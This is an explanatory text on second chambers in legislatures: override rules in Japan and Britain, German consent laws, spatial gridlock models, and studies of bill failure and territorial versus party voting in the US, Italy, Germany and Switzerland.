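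Komeito left the government after the LDP chose Sanae Takaichi as leader in October 2025, and the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) took its place. In the House of Representatives election of 8 February 2026, the LDP won 316 seats and Ishin 36, for a total of 352, according to Nippon.com's *A Landslide for Takaichi's LDP* (2026). The House of Councillors was not up for election, and the two parties held 101 and 19 seats there, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026).

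| | After July 2025 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing parties | LDP and Komeito | LDP and Ishin |
| Seats in the population chamber (465) | Fewer than half | 352 |
| Seats in the House of Councillors (248) | 122 | 120 |
| Effect of an objection by the councillors | Stops the bill unless other parties help override it | Delays the bill |

The government now had more representatives available for an override, although its position among the councillors had hardly changed and the constitution was the same. The LDP alone had six more than it needed, and with Ishin it could lose 42 votes to the other side and still succeed.

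A later example is Japan's bill to cut the consumption tax on food and drink from 8% to 1% for two years. It passed the lower house on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026), although a handful of LDP members, including former prime minister Shigeru Ishiba, walked out before the vote. According to Jiji Press's *FOCUS* (2026), the government had the support of 119 councillors on 28 November and needed 123 for a majority. The bill was still pending in the upper house, and the session was due to end on 12 December.

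The calendar gives the opposition some leverage. An outright rejection would let the representatives vote again immediately, but if the councillors did not vote, the 60 days would run until about 5 January, more than three weeks after the session's planned end. The government could extend the session, since the population chamber also has the last word on that, but this would take time and draw criticism, so the government may find it easier to find four more councillors.

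No ranking of these rules can hold for every government, as Britain and Japan show. A government with 55% of the seats in the population chamber can eventually overcome the Lords in Britain but cannot overcome the councillors in Japan. With 75%, it may have to wait a year in Britain but only 60 days in Japan. Russell notes that Japanese governments had earlier taken in more coalition partners than they needed in the population chamber, so that they would have a majority among the councillors.

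### What delay can win in Britain

Until 1911 the House of Lords could veto any bill. For most bills that start in the Commons, the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 replaced this veto with a power to delay. If the Lords do not agree to a bill, the Commons can pass it again in the next session and send it for royal assent without the Lords' agreement. At least twelve months must pass between the bill's second reading (the main debate) in the Commons in the first session and the final Commons vote to pass it in the second.

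This delay can be shorter than the year politicians often describe, because the year is counted from a point before the bill reaches the Lords. The government introduced the European Parliamentary Elections Bill in October 1997, the Lords amended it about a year later, and it became law under the Parliament Acts in January 1999, so the dispute delayed it by only a few months. When a session is long, the delay can exceed a year.

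Even so, Russell places the Lords towards the stronger end of chambers that can only delay. Poland's Senate has 30 days to consider a bill, and the population chamber can then override the Senate's decision at once. Svoren points out that even a short delay can upset a government's legislative calendar. A government near the end of its term may not have another session to try again.

The Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, which Russell puts at about a third of the total. The Lords keep an absolute veto over these, so governments tend to start their less controversial bills there. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, introduced in October 2024, looked like one of them, as it dealt mostly with subjects such as data sharing and digital identity. But many writers, musicians and other artists were angry that companies had trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems on their work without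 permission, and peers saw the bill as a chance to address this.

In January 2025 the Lords amended a bill to make AI developers comply with British copyright law and disclose whose work they had used. The clauses were proposed by Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House without a party. The Commons removed them. Between 12 May and 4 June the Lords voted four more times for some version of a disclosure duty, each time by a majority of more than a hundred, and the Commons returned the bill without it each time. Ministers once relied on financial privilege, the Commons' claim to decide alone on public money, because enforcing the duty would have required public spending. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later.

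The Lords did obtain a requirement in the Act that the government publish an economic impact assessment of its options on copyright and AI, and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. The report must cover disclosure by developers and the licensing of works. Ministers had first offered to publish both within twelve months, but the final text gave them nine, with a progress statement after six. The Act placed no new duty on AI companies, so it gave a songwriter no new right to find out whether a developer had used her songs.

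The Lords gained less than the number of votes might suggest, even though they could do more than delay the bill. Because it had started in their House, they could have let it die, and the government could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass it. Ministers would have had to begin again with a new bill in the Commons. A chamber that could only delay a bill by a month would therefore probably have gained less. The episode does show that a government may offer reports and deadlines to secure a chamber's agreement while keeping its policy.

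### Consent and objection in Germany

German law divides bills into consent laws and objection laws. A consent law cannot pass unless the Bundesrat approves it. The Bundesrat can only object to an objection law, after negotiations in a joint committee, and the Bundestag can then override the objection under the matching majorities described above. Constitutional amendments need consent, as do many laws that affect the states' finances or administration. A single clause that requires consent makes the whole bill a consent law, so governments sometimes split a bill in two so that only one part is subject to the veto.

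The Bundesrat's voting rule makes the difference between consent laws and objection laws greater than it looks. Any decision takes 35 of the 69 votes, so abstentions make it harder both to approve a consent law and to object to an objection law. Because each state votes as a block, it usually abstains when the parties governing it disagree. Suppose that states with 34 votes support a government bill, states with 10 oppose it and states with 25 abstain. A consent law would fail by one vote, while an objection law would pass because its opponents would be 25 votes short of an objection.

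Published figures for the size of each class vary. Russell put consent laws at about half of government bills, and Bulmer's 2017 primer gives about 60%, which better fits the years before 2006. A constitutional reform that year reduced the grounds on which a law needs consent and, in exchange, gave the states more room to organise their own administration. Since then, roughly two fifths of federal laws have been consent laws and three fifths objection laws.

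Counting the bills that need the Bundesrat's consent understates the power it kept. Its consent is required for laws on taxes whose revenue goes partly or wholly to the states or their municipalities, including income tax and value added tax. A government could therefore pass most of its bills over the Bundesrat's objection and still be unable to enact the tax plans it won an election on.

South Africa adopted a version of this division and also varies how the second chamber votes. On bills that concern the provinces, each province has one vote, five of the nine must agree, and the population chamber needs a two-thirds majority to override them. On other bills, members of the second chamber vote individually, and the population chamber can override them by an ordinary majority. The second chamber therefore has a strong veto over provincial bills but is closer to an ordinary revising chamber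 on the rest.

Limiting a second chamber's strongest powers to listed subjects lets the constituent units protect what most concerns them without giving them the same power over all other legislation. But somebody has to decide which class a bill belongs to, and both sides have an interest in that decision.

### Whether amendments survive

An asymmetric second chamber can influence policy even when the government has the power to override it. In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), Meg Russell and Maria Sciara tracked the British government's defeats in the Lords after 1999 and found that ministers had largely accepted about four in ten. In most of these cases, the Commons majority could have insisted on its own version.

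This figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that only an absolute veto matters. But some of the bills will have started in the Lords, which could still veto those bills absolutely, and a minister may accept a defeat because the amendment is harmless. The figure comes from one chamber in one period, so it would be rash to expect the same of the Irish Senate.

Counting amendments can also misrepresent the Lords' power, because ministers propose many of them and the Commons nearly always accepts those. Including ministers' amendments would make the Lords look very powerful, but excluding them all would miss the ones a minister wrote because peers had threatened to defeat the government. Svoren argues that a second chamber makes such retreats easier, since a minister can promise to reconsider a question without losing face.

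A strict count of successful amendments would understate the Lords' influence on the data bill. The Lords defeated the government five times on copyright and AI, and although no disclosure duty survived, the Act contains reporting duties that ministers had not originally planned. For the Dutch Senate the count would always be zero, even when the government has rewritten a bill to get it through, because the Senate cannot amend bills.

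## How a differently composed chamber changes which laws can pass

Counts of defeats and amendments cover only introduced bills. To work out which policy changes a second chamber rules out, political scientists use a spatial model, which places the possible policies on a line and gives each legislator a favourite point on it.

Suppose the invented federation is setting pollution limits, which can be anywhere from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). Each member prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their favourite point. In a chamber that decides by majority, the outcome depends on the median member, who has as many colleagues favouring stricter limits as looser ones. If the median member supports a bill that relaxes the limits, so does everyone who favours looser limits, and together they have a majority. The same is true of a bill that tightens the limits and the members who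 favour stricter ones.

Suppose members from State A favour 40, members from B favour 60 and members from C favour 80. A has 70 of the 100 seats in the population chamber, so the median there is 40. Each state has ten seats in the equal-unit chamber, so the median there is 60, and it would still be 60 if C's members favoured 100. Equal seats give the deciding vote to the state whose members hold the middle position, here B, rather than to the smallest state.

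### What an absolute veto prevents

The population chamber writes the bill, and the equal-unit chamber can accept or reject it but not amend it. If the bill fails, the existing policy stays. Members know one another's favourite points and vote for the bill if they are indifferent. Without a second chamber, the population chamber would choose 40 every time.

If the existing policy is 90, B's members are 30 points away from it, so they would accept anything from 30 to 90. The population chamber proposes 40, which passes. The equal-unit chamber does not change the outcome, even though it has an absolute veto and a very different membership.

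If the existing policy is 70, B's members are only 10 points away, and the lowest figure they will accept is 50. A's members would rather have 40, but they prefer 50 to 70, so the population chamber proposes 50 and the bill passes.

If the existing policy is 50, B's members will reject any reduction, and A's members have no reason to propose an increase. The policy stays at 50, and there may never be a bill to vote on.

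The same is true of every policy between 40 and 60, because any move that pleases one median member displeases the other. This range is the gridlock interval, and its width is the distance between the two medians. Outside it, both median members want to move policy in the same direction. Let P be the population median, E a higher equal-unit median, and q an existing policy higher than both. The new policy is then P or 2E − q, whichever is higher. If q is 70, the new policy is 120 − 70, or 50. If q is 80 or more, the new policy is P, the population chamber's favourite. The new policy is also P when q is below P, since both median members then want stricter limits.

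Proposal power affects where policies outside the interval end up, but not the interval's width. If the equal-unit chamber wrote the bills and the population chamber could only accept or reject them, policies at 70 and 90 would both move to 60. A chamber that can veto bills but not introduce them therefore has less influence over the new policy, even if its veto is absolute. Cecilia Testa's survey chapter, also called *Bicameralism*, finds that 15 of 25 two-chamber legislatures let the second chamber amend bills, while the other ten let it only accept or reject them. Where both chambers can change the text, the result depends on how well each can bargain.

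A gridlock interval also slows policy's response to public opinion. Suppose voters start to want stricter limits and every member's favourite point rises by five. The medians are now 45 and 65, but a policy at 50 still cannot move. A single chamber would have moved policy from 40 to 45. This fits the finding in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig, 2023) that a strong second chamber makes policy less responsive to changes in public opinion. Whether that is a fault depends on the policy. Tsebelis (2000) observes in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that people who like the existing policy will also like the institutions that make it hard to change.

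### Adding an override

Now suppose the population chamber can override a rejection by a two-thirds vote. A's members could do this alone if they all agreed, so suppose also that members from the same state prefer different limits. The medians are still 40 and 60. If the population chamber's members are ordered from the loosest preferred limit to the strictest, the pivotal member for an override is two thirds of the way along and favours 48.

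If the existing policy is 70, the pivotal member is 22 points away and would accept anything down to 26. The population chamber can therefore pass 40 over the equal-unit chamber's objection. If the existing policy is 50, the pivotal member is two points away and will accept nothing below 46, so the policy moves to 46.

| Existing policy | Population chamber alone | Equal-unit chamber has an absolute veto | Two thirds can override the veto |
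|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 (no change) | 46 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 (no change) | 45 (no change) |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The gridlock interval has shrunk from 40–60 to 40–48. Its upper end now depends on a moderate member of the population chamber, so it would stay at 48 even if the equal-unit median moved from 60 to 90. Under an override rule, the equal-unit chamber therefore protects the smaller states only as far as some members from the large state sympathise with them. A higher override threshold moves the pivotal member further from 40. Once that member is at 60 or beyond, the override does not help the population chamber, because the equal-unit chamber is at least as easy to persuade.

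If a simple majority can override a veto, the pivotal member is the median member and the gridlock interval disappears. *Veto Games*, an analysis of executive vetoes, concludes that such a veto is the same as no veto. That is true in the model, which leaves out losses from delay.

### When the second chamber drops out

If both medians are at 40, the equal-unit chamber accepts every bill that the population chamber wants to pass, and all policies move to 40. Tsebelis calls this absorption, where an additional veto player makes no difference because its position lies between those of the existing ones. With chambers at 40 and 60, a president who favours 50 can veto bills but never has reason to block one that both chambers prefer. A president who favours 75 widens the gridlock interval to 40–75.

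Tsebelis gives the example of French President Mitterrand, who refused to sign ordinances (decrees with the force of law) from a right-wing government. The government then had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A president from the government's own side would have signed the ordinances, and the choice between ordinance and law would have mattered little.

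Absorption can happen even when seats per person are very unequal. If C's members move from 80 to 20 and everything else stays the same, A is in the middle of both chambers, both medians are 40, and the equal-unit chamber has no effect on policy. Over-representing small states changes which laws can pass only if it moves the median, and it won't if the small states are on opposite sides of the large one.

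To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis starts with the bodies whose consent the constitution requires. If the same parties always make up the majority in one of these bodies, he replaces the body with those parties. He then removes any player that the others absorb. For Germany, he would begin with the parties governing in the Bundestag and add another only if they needed it for a majority in the Bundesrat. The method works best where members vote with their parties.

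The absorption rule has exceptions. A chamber whose median is 40 may need more than a simple majority to end debate, and if the member who completes that larger majority is at 45, policies between 40 and 45 cannot be changed. The rule also assumes that everyone knows what a bill will do. Testa describes a model by James Rogers in which two chambers with identical aims pass better laws than one, because each forms its own judgment of the facts. She also reports that a lobby seeking a new law must pay for votes in both chambers, which raises the price even if the two medians agree.

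### Several issues at once

Most bills deal with more than one issue. A pollution law might set both emission limits and compensation for firms that have to close, and a member who is moderate on one may be extreme on the other. There is usually no median member whose position decides the outcome on such bills, and each version can lose a majority vote to some other version.

Suppose a single chamber consists of three equal groups choosing among packages X, Y and Z.

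| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Group 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Group 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a chamber has three groups, any two of which form a majority, and must choose among three packages, X, Y and Z. Groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, groups 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Whichever package is law, a majority would vote to replace it. If a second chamber must also approve any change, and most of its members prefer X to Z, then Z can no longer replace X. Y cannot replace X either, because most of the original chamber prefers X to Y, so X stays in place once it is law.

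The core is the set of policies that no permitted majority can replace. On the pollution line, the core of the population chamber alone is 40, and the core of the two chambers together is everything from 40 to 60. With two or more issues, a single chamber rarely has a core. Tsebelis and Money cite Charles Plott's proof of this in *The core and the uncovered set of bicameral legislatures*. In a chamber with an odd number of members, a core exists only at some member's favourite policy, and only if the other members form pairs with exactly opposite interests. Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller argued in 1987 that dividing the legislators into two chambers can break the circle, because some of the majorities that would have replaced a policy in a single chamber are not majorities in both.

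*Bicameralism and the Core* (Miller, Hammond and Kile 1996) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants in two chambers had to choose a policy. The outcome was almost always in the core that the theory predicted. When the experimenters divided the participants between the chambers differently, the chosen policy changed. The experiment tested the theory's logic under simplified conditions, without parties or voters, and it leaves open how well real legislators know one another's preferences.

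Gridlock is also less absolute when policies differ on several issues than when they differ on only one. Tsebelis treats a large chamber almost as if it were one person at the centre of the "yolk", a small circle in the middle of the members' favourite points. If the existing policy is a distance d from that centre and the yolk has radius r, every policy that a majority prefers to the existing one lies within d + 2r of the centre. One person at the centre would accept only policies within d. The extra 2r arises because different majorities can form in a chamber, and it usually shrinks as the number of members grows. It may allow two chambers to agree on small changes where two individuals would be deadlocked. Tsebelis offers this as a reason why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes were possible later.

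### Rejected bills in American states

Rejection rates are a poor test of the model, because chambers that are far apart may still never reject each other's bills. In the worked example, the population chamber sends the equal-unit chamber a bill setting policy at 50 when the existing policy is 70, and sends nothing when the existing policy is 50, so the equal-unit chamber never rejects anything. Pedrazzani and Zucchini explain in *‘Useless Approvals’. Italian Bicameralism and its Decisional Capacity* that a powerful second chamber should leave almost no visible trace if legislators know what it will accept and care only about the final law. Rejections happen when legislators misjudge the other chamber, or when they pass a bill to impress voters and do not mind if it fails.

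Brown and Garlick studied more than 180,000 state bills using the measure of distance that the model calls for, the gap between the two chambers' median members on a common ideological scale. On average, the second chamber to receive a bill passed it 73% of the time. A fairly large gap (one standard deviation above average) lowered this rate by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a fairly small one (one standard deviation below), and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Having different parties in control of the two chambers lowered the rate by five or six points, although one of the three estimates was not statistically significant.

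The length of the legislative session was a much better predictor. The same relative increase in session length lowered the pass rate by about 11 points. Legislators' salaries and other spending per member, which covers staff, had no clear effect once Brown and Garlick allowed for session length. They argue that members with little time let the other chamber's bills through because they cannot examine them properly. Utah's legislators passed an average of 462 bills a year in sessions of 33 working days. The typical successful bill got about four minutes of floor time in the chamber where it began and about two in the other, excluding estimated voting time.

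In this sort of legislature, a second chamber might even increase the number of laws, because bills can start in two places. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* explains why. If each chamber passes 80 bills of its own and accepts 70% of the other's, 112 become law, more than if a single chamber passed 100. The number of laws is therefore a poor guide to whether a second chamber is blocking change.

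Distance may have mattered so little in these states for several reasons. The same two parties compete for both chambers, both chambers represent population, and different parties controlled them in only 9% of the cases, so few states can have looked like a federation with medians at 40 and 60. Many bills also never reach the other chamber. In the full set of about 675,000 bills that Brown and Garlick tracked, more than two thirds died in the chamber where they started and fewer than 8% died in the second. Most of the early deaths probably had nothing to do with the other chamber, but some sponsors and leaders will have dropped bills that they expected it to reject. *Governing through gridlock*, another study of US states, found that under divided government a smaller share of the bills introduced apply to the whole state and a larger share to single districts. This is consistent with legislators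 avoiding subjects on which they are likely to be blocked.

Anticipation cannot explain everything, because about a quarter of the bills that passed one chamber failed in the other, so many legislators either guessed wrong or did not care. Brown and Garlick also found no sign that ideological distance had more effect in well-resourced legislatures, whose members have time to act on their disagreements. Their study is good evidence that rejections depend more on time than on ideology.

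*Stalemate in the States* (Crosson 2019) gives more support to the idea of a gridlock interval. Crosson studied rules that let majority-party leaders keep bills off the voting calendar, which usually widen the interval by adding another player who can stop a bill. States with these rules passed fewer bills and complied less with the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law of 2010. But the study tested the effect of party leaders' power, not the effect of distance between the chambers.

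### Failed bills in Italy

Italy is a better test of distance because its two chambers have equal powers and their party balance has varied. Pedrazzani and Zucchini followed 5,649 bills that passed at least one chamber between 1979 and 2018, leaving out treaties and combining bills that parliament debated together. About 20% never became law.

For each bill, they calculated the share of one chamber's seats that would have to change parties for its makeup to match the other chamber's. This share ranged from 5% to 22%. Their estimates imply that each additional five percentage points multiplied a bill's odds of failure by about 1.7 in one statistical model and 2.4 in another. The larger figure comes from comparing bills within the same parliamentary term, so Italy's changes of electoral system alone do not explain it. They also accounted for the time left in the term, the type of bill and changes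 of government.

These results support the prediction that differently composed chambers agree less often. The evidence is weaker for the measure closest to the spatial model, the distance between the two chambers' median parties. Each extra point of distance on a 20-point scale raised the odds of failure by 12% to 17%, but only the higher estimate was significant at the 5% level.

The effect also depended on who introduced the bill. The distance between the median parties made almost no difference for government bills. An Italian government needs the confidence of both chambers, so ministers have good reason to find out what each will accept before proposing a bill. An ordinary member knows less about the other chamber and can still take credit with voters for a bill that fails there. Pedrazzani and Zucchini expected this pattern, and it suggests that a second chamber is least likely to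 reject bills from the people who know most about it.

### Early compromise in Germany

German governments have often faced a strong opposition in the Bundesrat, yet Manow and Burkhart (2007), in *Legislative Self-Restraint Under Divided Government in Germany, 1976–2002*, report that the chamber usually vetoed fewer than 3% of the bills that needed its consent. They suspected that ministers were compromising in advance. If so, the main opposition party should vote against fewer government bills in the Bundestag when it controls the Bundesrat, but only on consent bills, since the Bundestag can override the Bundesrat on objection bills.

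They tested this on 1,935 bills, excluding treaties, constitutional amendments and free votes. The table gives the share of these bills that the main opposition party voted against, first when the Bundestag passed the bill and then at the last vote, after any negotiations with the Bundesrat.

| Majority in the Bundesrat | Consent bills, first vote | Consent bills, last vote | Objection bills, first vote | Objection bills, last vote |
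|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 32% | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| Neither side | 29% | 20% | 32% | 30% |
| Opposition | 23% | 12% | 31% | 29% |

Resistance to consent bills fell as the opposition parties gained strength in the Bundesrat, and it had already fallen before the Bundesrat voted. Nothing similar happened with objection bills. Counting only vetoes would have missed nearly all of this effect.

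This comparison is weaker because governments can split bills to keep controversial parts clear of the Bundesrat's absolute veto. The opposition voted against a higher share of objection bills when it controlled the Bundesrat, which could be a sign of such splitting. If so, in some cases that look like compromise, governments were avoiding the veto. The votes also do not measure how far ministers moved from the policy they wanted, such as whether a change from 70 to 40 became a change from 70 to 50.

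A government that expects the Bundesrat to change hands can also alter its timetable. In *Temporal Strategies*, Garwe, Engst and colleagues (2022) examined 1,966 government bills from 1998 to 2013. In March 2010, for example, the governing parties held 37 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, but they could lose six of these, and their majority, in North Rhine-Westphalia's election that May. When a state election could cost the government its majority, consent bills took an average of 49 days to get through the Bundestag, compared with 73 in normal times and 109 when an election could give it a majority. The averages for objection bills, in the same order, were 73, 85 and 100 days, so ministers seem to have adjusted their timetable less when they could override the Bundesrat. Only 120 of the bills came shortly before an election that could have changed the majority, so the exact number of days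 is uncertain.

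## Whether members of equal-unit chambers vote by territory or by party

So far, the members from each state in the invented federation have wanted whatever suited that state, but real members also belong to parties. Suppose Party X holds six of each state's ten seats in the equal-unit chamber and Party Y holds the other four. X's leaders introduce a bill that moves money from B and C to A. If members vote for their states' interests, the bill fails by 20 votes to 10. If they vote with their parties, it passes by 18 to 12, with six of the votes for it coming from C.

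Equal seats protect a territory only if its members in the chamber have a reason to side with it when their party wants something else. That depends on who chooses them and who later decides whether they keep the seat or get a better job. If people in the territory make both decisions, a member who votes against its interests may lose the seat or miss out on a better job. A national party can weaken this incentive by picking the candidates, paying for their campaigns or handing out committee posts, provided its leaders can see how members vote.

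It is not always clear what siding with C would mean. C's government and its voters may want different things, and on a subject such as pensions its voters may be as divided as voters anywhere else. Freiburghaus, Arens and Mueller (2020) argue in *With or against their region?* that popular election makes senators agents of their voters or parties but rarely of territories, by which they mainly mean the units' governments.

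Switzerland is a good place to test whether members vote by territory or by party. Its chambers have equal powers, and the cantons are the electoral districts for both, so a canton's members in both chambers answer to the same voters. Frequent referendums show what those voters want. Parliament elects the government for four years and cannot remove it early, so members can defy their party without bringing the government down. Voting by territory is therefore easier than in most parliamentary systems, and if it is rare in Switzerland, it is probably rarer elsewhere.

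### Party colleagues in the two Swiss chambers

Members of the Swiss second chamber, the Council of States, like to stress their independence. Jean-René Fournier, its president in 2019, wrote in the foreword to *Der Ständerat* (Mueller and Vatter 2020) that members owe their canton at least as much loyalty as their party and often have to depart from the party's position. The official lists of votes leave out members' party groups because, according to a Swiss Parliament factsheet, the groups matter less in the Council of States than in the population chamber, the National Council.

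Bütikofer and Hug (2010), in *The Swiss Upper House*, used a survey and voting records to compare the ideological positions of members of the two chambers. Members of the same party hardly differed between the chambers. The survey suggested that the Council of States was more conservative overall because left-wing parties had a smaller share of its seats, but the votes did not show this consistently. These results give little support to the idea that the second chamber has its own outlook.

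But an ideological position summarises many votes. A Social Democrat from a mountain canton could vote with her party on taxes, pensions and defence, break with it over an Alpine road, and still look like any other Social Democrat. So the study is good evidence that the second chamber has no distinct ideology, but only weak evidence that its members never put their canton before their party. Individual votes were also hard to study at the time because members voted by a show of hands, which cameras had recorded only since 2006.

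The show of hands also gave members some cover from their parties. In 2012 Politnetz, an organisation that filmed the votes, noticed a miscount on a bill about snakeskin imports. The chamber had officially rejected the bill by 19 to 18, with its president casting the deciding vote, but the film showed a majority of 19 to 17 in favour. The error received wide press coverage, and in 2014 the chamber switched to electronic voting and began publishing individual votes on final bills.

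Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2015), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, used this change to test whether members behave differently when others can easily check their votes. They recovered the earlier votes from video and examined almost 300 final votes between 2011 and 2015. They used the National Council as a control group because it voted on the same texts, usually on the same day, and its procedure did not change. After the switch, members of the Council of States became 2.9 percentage points less likely to break with their party. The effect was strongest in the Social Democrats and the People's Party, the largest parties at each end of the political spectrum.

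Voters could also check on members more easily, so the figure is the net result of pressure from voters and parties. Members moved towards their parties, which suggests that party pressure grew more. The share of bills that passed did not change, at least in the short run. Swiss parties are usually united on final votes, so the effect could be different on amendments, which the study did not cover.

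### Proposals that come from a canton

Members' votes for their canton are easiest to identify when the canton has stated what it wants. Any Swiss canton can submit an initiative asking the federal parliament to draft a measure. Freiburghaus and colleagues used these initiatives to test whether members who also held a cantonal or local office were better at defending their territory. They recorded the offices held by 986 members of both chambers from 1985 to 2018. About 19% held a cantonal or local office at any one time.

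The test of how members voted was much narrower. It covered 84 initiatives from 2008 to 2018 and only the National Council, the population chamber, because records for the Council of States were too limited. The evidence of territorial voting therefore comes only from the National Council. It is reasonable to assume, though untested here, that the Council of States would show at least as much.

Members from the canton that had submitted an initiative had about 5.5 times the odds of supporting it, other things being equal. Their average predicted chance of voting yes was 51%, compared with 41% for members from other cantons. The gap looks modest because a member's vote is usually easy to predict from the party's position. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises a 50% chance to 85%, but a 2% chance to only 10%.

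In the same estimates, each extra percentage point of support among a member's party colleagues raised the odds of a yes vote by about 8%. Coming from the canton that submitted the proposal raised the odds roughly as much as 22 extra points of party support. That is enough to change the votes of many members whose parties are divided, but rarely enough when a party is united against the proposal. Freiburghaus and colleagues conclude that territorial interests can outweigh party ties, which is true in this limited sense.

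In 2011, for example, the canton of Lucerne asked for more federal money for the Swiss Museum of Transport, which is in the city of Lucerne. All the canton's members in the National Council, who came from six parties, voted for the request, but the chamber narrowly rejected it. A canton whose members vote together still needs votes from other cantons, and those cantons had no local interest in the museum.

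Members' support for the initiatives depended on where their voters lived. Holding a second office did not have the expected effect. Members with a local office were no more likely than others to support the initiatives in general, and those with a cantonal office had about half the odds of doing so. Freiburghaus and colleagues suggest that cantonal politicians may have seen other cantons' requests as a challenge to their own.

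The initiatives are an imperfect measure of territorial interests. Some are meant mainly as signals, and one concerned a ban on Indonesian palm oil, which has little to do with the cantons in particular. Supporting an initiative also commits a member to little, since it is only a request that parliament prepare a measure. A member might vote for her canton's initiative and later vote with her party on the resulting bill.

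### Members who changed chambers

If members of the second chamber vote differently, the reason could be the office or the kind of person who wins it. In *Politicians change their behavior and fulfill public expectations after achieving office*, Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2017) tried to separate the two by following 32 politicians who moved from the National Council to the Council of States while representing the same canton and broadly the same voters.

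The study compared members' votes on 156 proposals from 1996 to 2015 with the results of later referendums on the same texts. A vote counted as congruent if it agreed with the majority of voters in the member's canton. Members who changed chambers cast 1,532 votes before the move and 769 afterwards. The comparison group was National Council members who stayed.

Before they moved, the 32 members agreed with their cantons' voters about as often as their colleagues did. Afterwards, their agreement rose by 7 to 8 percentage points relative to members who stayed. This was slightly more than the average difference between the chambers, where members agreed with their canton's majority 70.9% of the time in the Council of States and 64.8% in the National Council. The movers also followed their party's recommendations less often. Bailer, Bütikofer and Hug (2018), in *Changing Places in Parliament*,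 also found that movers' votes and other activities changed considerably, which they attributed to the different electoral rules.

Most cantons elect their National Council members by proportional representation, so a candidate can succeed by appealing to one party's supporters. All cantons except Jura and Neuchâtel use majority elections for the Council of States, usually with a second round if too few candidates win a majority in the first. According to the Swiss Parliament, 22 of the 46 seats went to a second round in 2019. Candidates who need a majority have good reason to seek votes from outside their own party.

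Some of the change may therefore have little to do with territory. Portmann and colleagues also compared members' votes with the nationwide referendum results. After moving, members came about 5 points closer to the national majority, and a further 4 points closer to the majority in their canton. Only those 4 points are clearly territorial, and that estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The other 5 points look like a move towards the average voter, which majority elections might also produce in a chamber with seats allocated by population.

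The explanation for the change is also unsettled. In the 2017 draft, Portmann and colleagues found no sign that members moved closer to their voters as an election approached, so they attributed the change to what the public expects of the office. The title of the published version, *Incentives dominate selection* (2022), instead credits electoral rules and voters' preferences. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because nearly everyone who switched chambers changed office and electoral system on the same day.

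Personality also plays some part. *Voters elect politicians who closely matched their preferences* (Eichenberger, Stadelmann and Portmann, 2012) examined National Council members who stood for the Council of States and found that those who had agreed more often with their canton's voters were more likely to win. This and the later finding that members who went on to the Council of States had been no different from their colleagues can both be true, because the studies used different comparison groups. The earlier study compared winners with losing candidates, while the later one compared winners with all National Council members, most of whom may never have stood. Voters could therefore have picked the candidates who agreed with them most often, even if the candidates as a group agreed with them slightly less often than the chamber as a whole.

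The study covers only 32 politicians who changed chambers, and only proposals that went to a referendum. It is still the best evidence that the same politician will vote differently in a different chamber.

The Swiss results are compatible. A member who changes seven votes in a hundred is still recognisably a member of her party, so Bütikofer and Hug could find almost no ideological difference between colleagues while Portmann et al. found a clear change in behaviour. A few votes can matter in a chamber of 46, as they did on the snakeskin bill. But when members break with their parties to support different cantons, their votes will often cancel out unless several cantons want the same thing.

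The Swiss evidence also concerns cantons' voters more than their governments. The constitution forbids anyone to instruct members of parliament how to vote, and the cantonal governments have complained that the Council of States no longer conveys their interests. Since 1993 they have lobbied the federal government through a conference of their own. A chapter in the book edited by Mueller and Vatter discusses whether this conference represents the cantons' interests better than the Council of States does.

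### Delegates who take instructions

A constitution can give unit governments more control by letting them send delegates and tell those delegates how to vote. The following chambers differ in who chooses the members and how freely the members vote.

| Chamber | Who chooses the members | How they vote |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Council of States | Voters in each canton | Individually; instructions are forbidden |
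| Canadian Senate | In practice, the prime minister | Individually; members stay until 75 |
| German Bundesrat | State governments | One block per state, as its government decides |
| South African National Council of Provinces | Provincial legislatures and premiers | On provincial bills, one vote per province, as its legislature instructs |
| Russian Federation Council | Regional governors and legislatures, and the president | Individually |

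A Canadian senator does not need anyone's approval to keep the seat, so she is independent of both the prime minister who appointed her and her province, which cannot reward or punish her. Delegates to Germany's Bundesrat, by contrast, are members of their state government, which can replace them at any time, so they will defend the state's interests if that government wants them to. The state's officials also know from experience what a federal law will cost to administer.

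But parties also run the state governments. When the federal opposition controls enough of them, it can use the Bundesrat against the federal government, which is why Manow and Burkhart found ministers compromising in advance. In the 1970s the political scientist Gerhard Lehmbruch argued that competition between parties conflicted with the bargaining that German federalism requires. His argument has been hard to test because the Bundesrat rarely documents how each state voted in the full chamber. *Die „Veralltäglichung“ von Parteipolitik im Bundesrat?* (Finke and Souris, 2017) presents a dataset of the states' committee votes that makes systematic analysis possible.

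Instructing delegates therefore moves the conflict between party and territory into the state government. A state premier who belongs to the chancellor's party may still demand more money for the state, because voters there will judge the premier by the state's schools and roads. Where parties that are rivals in federal politics govern a state together, neither can simply commit the state's votes to its own federal leaders.

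In South Africa, each province sends ten delegates, including its premier, and instructs them on provincial bills. From 1994 to 2024, the African National Congress (ANC) had a majority in the national population chamber and led at least seven of the nine provincial governments, including all nine from 2004 to 2009. For much of this time, its national leaders also chose the premiers of the provinces it won, so a premier who organised opposition to a national bill would have been defying the people who could end her career. The national party therefore had great influence over the provinces that instructed the delegates.

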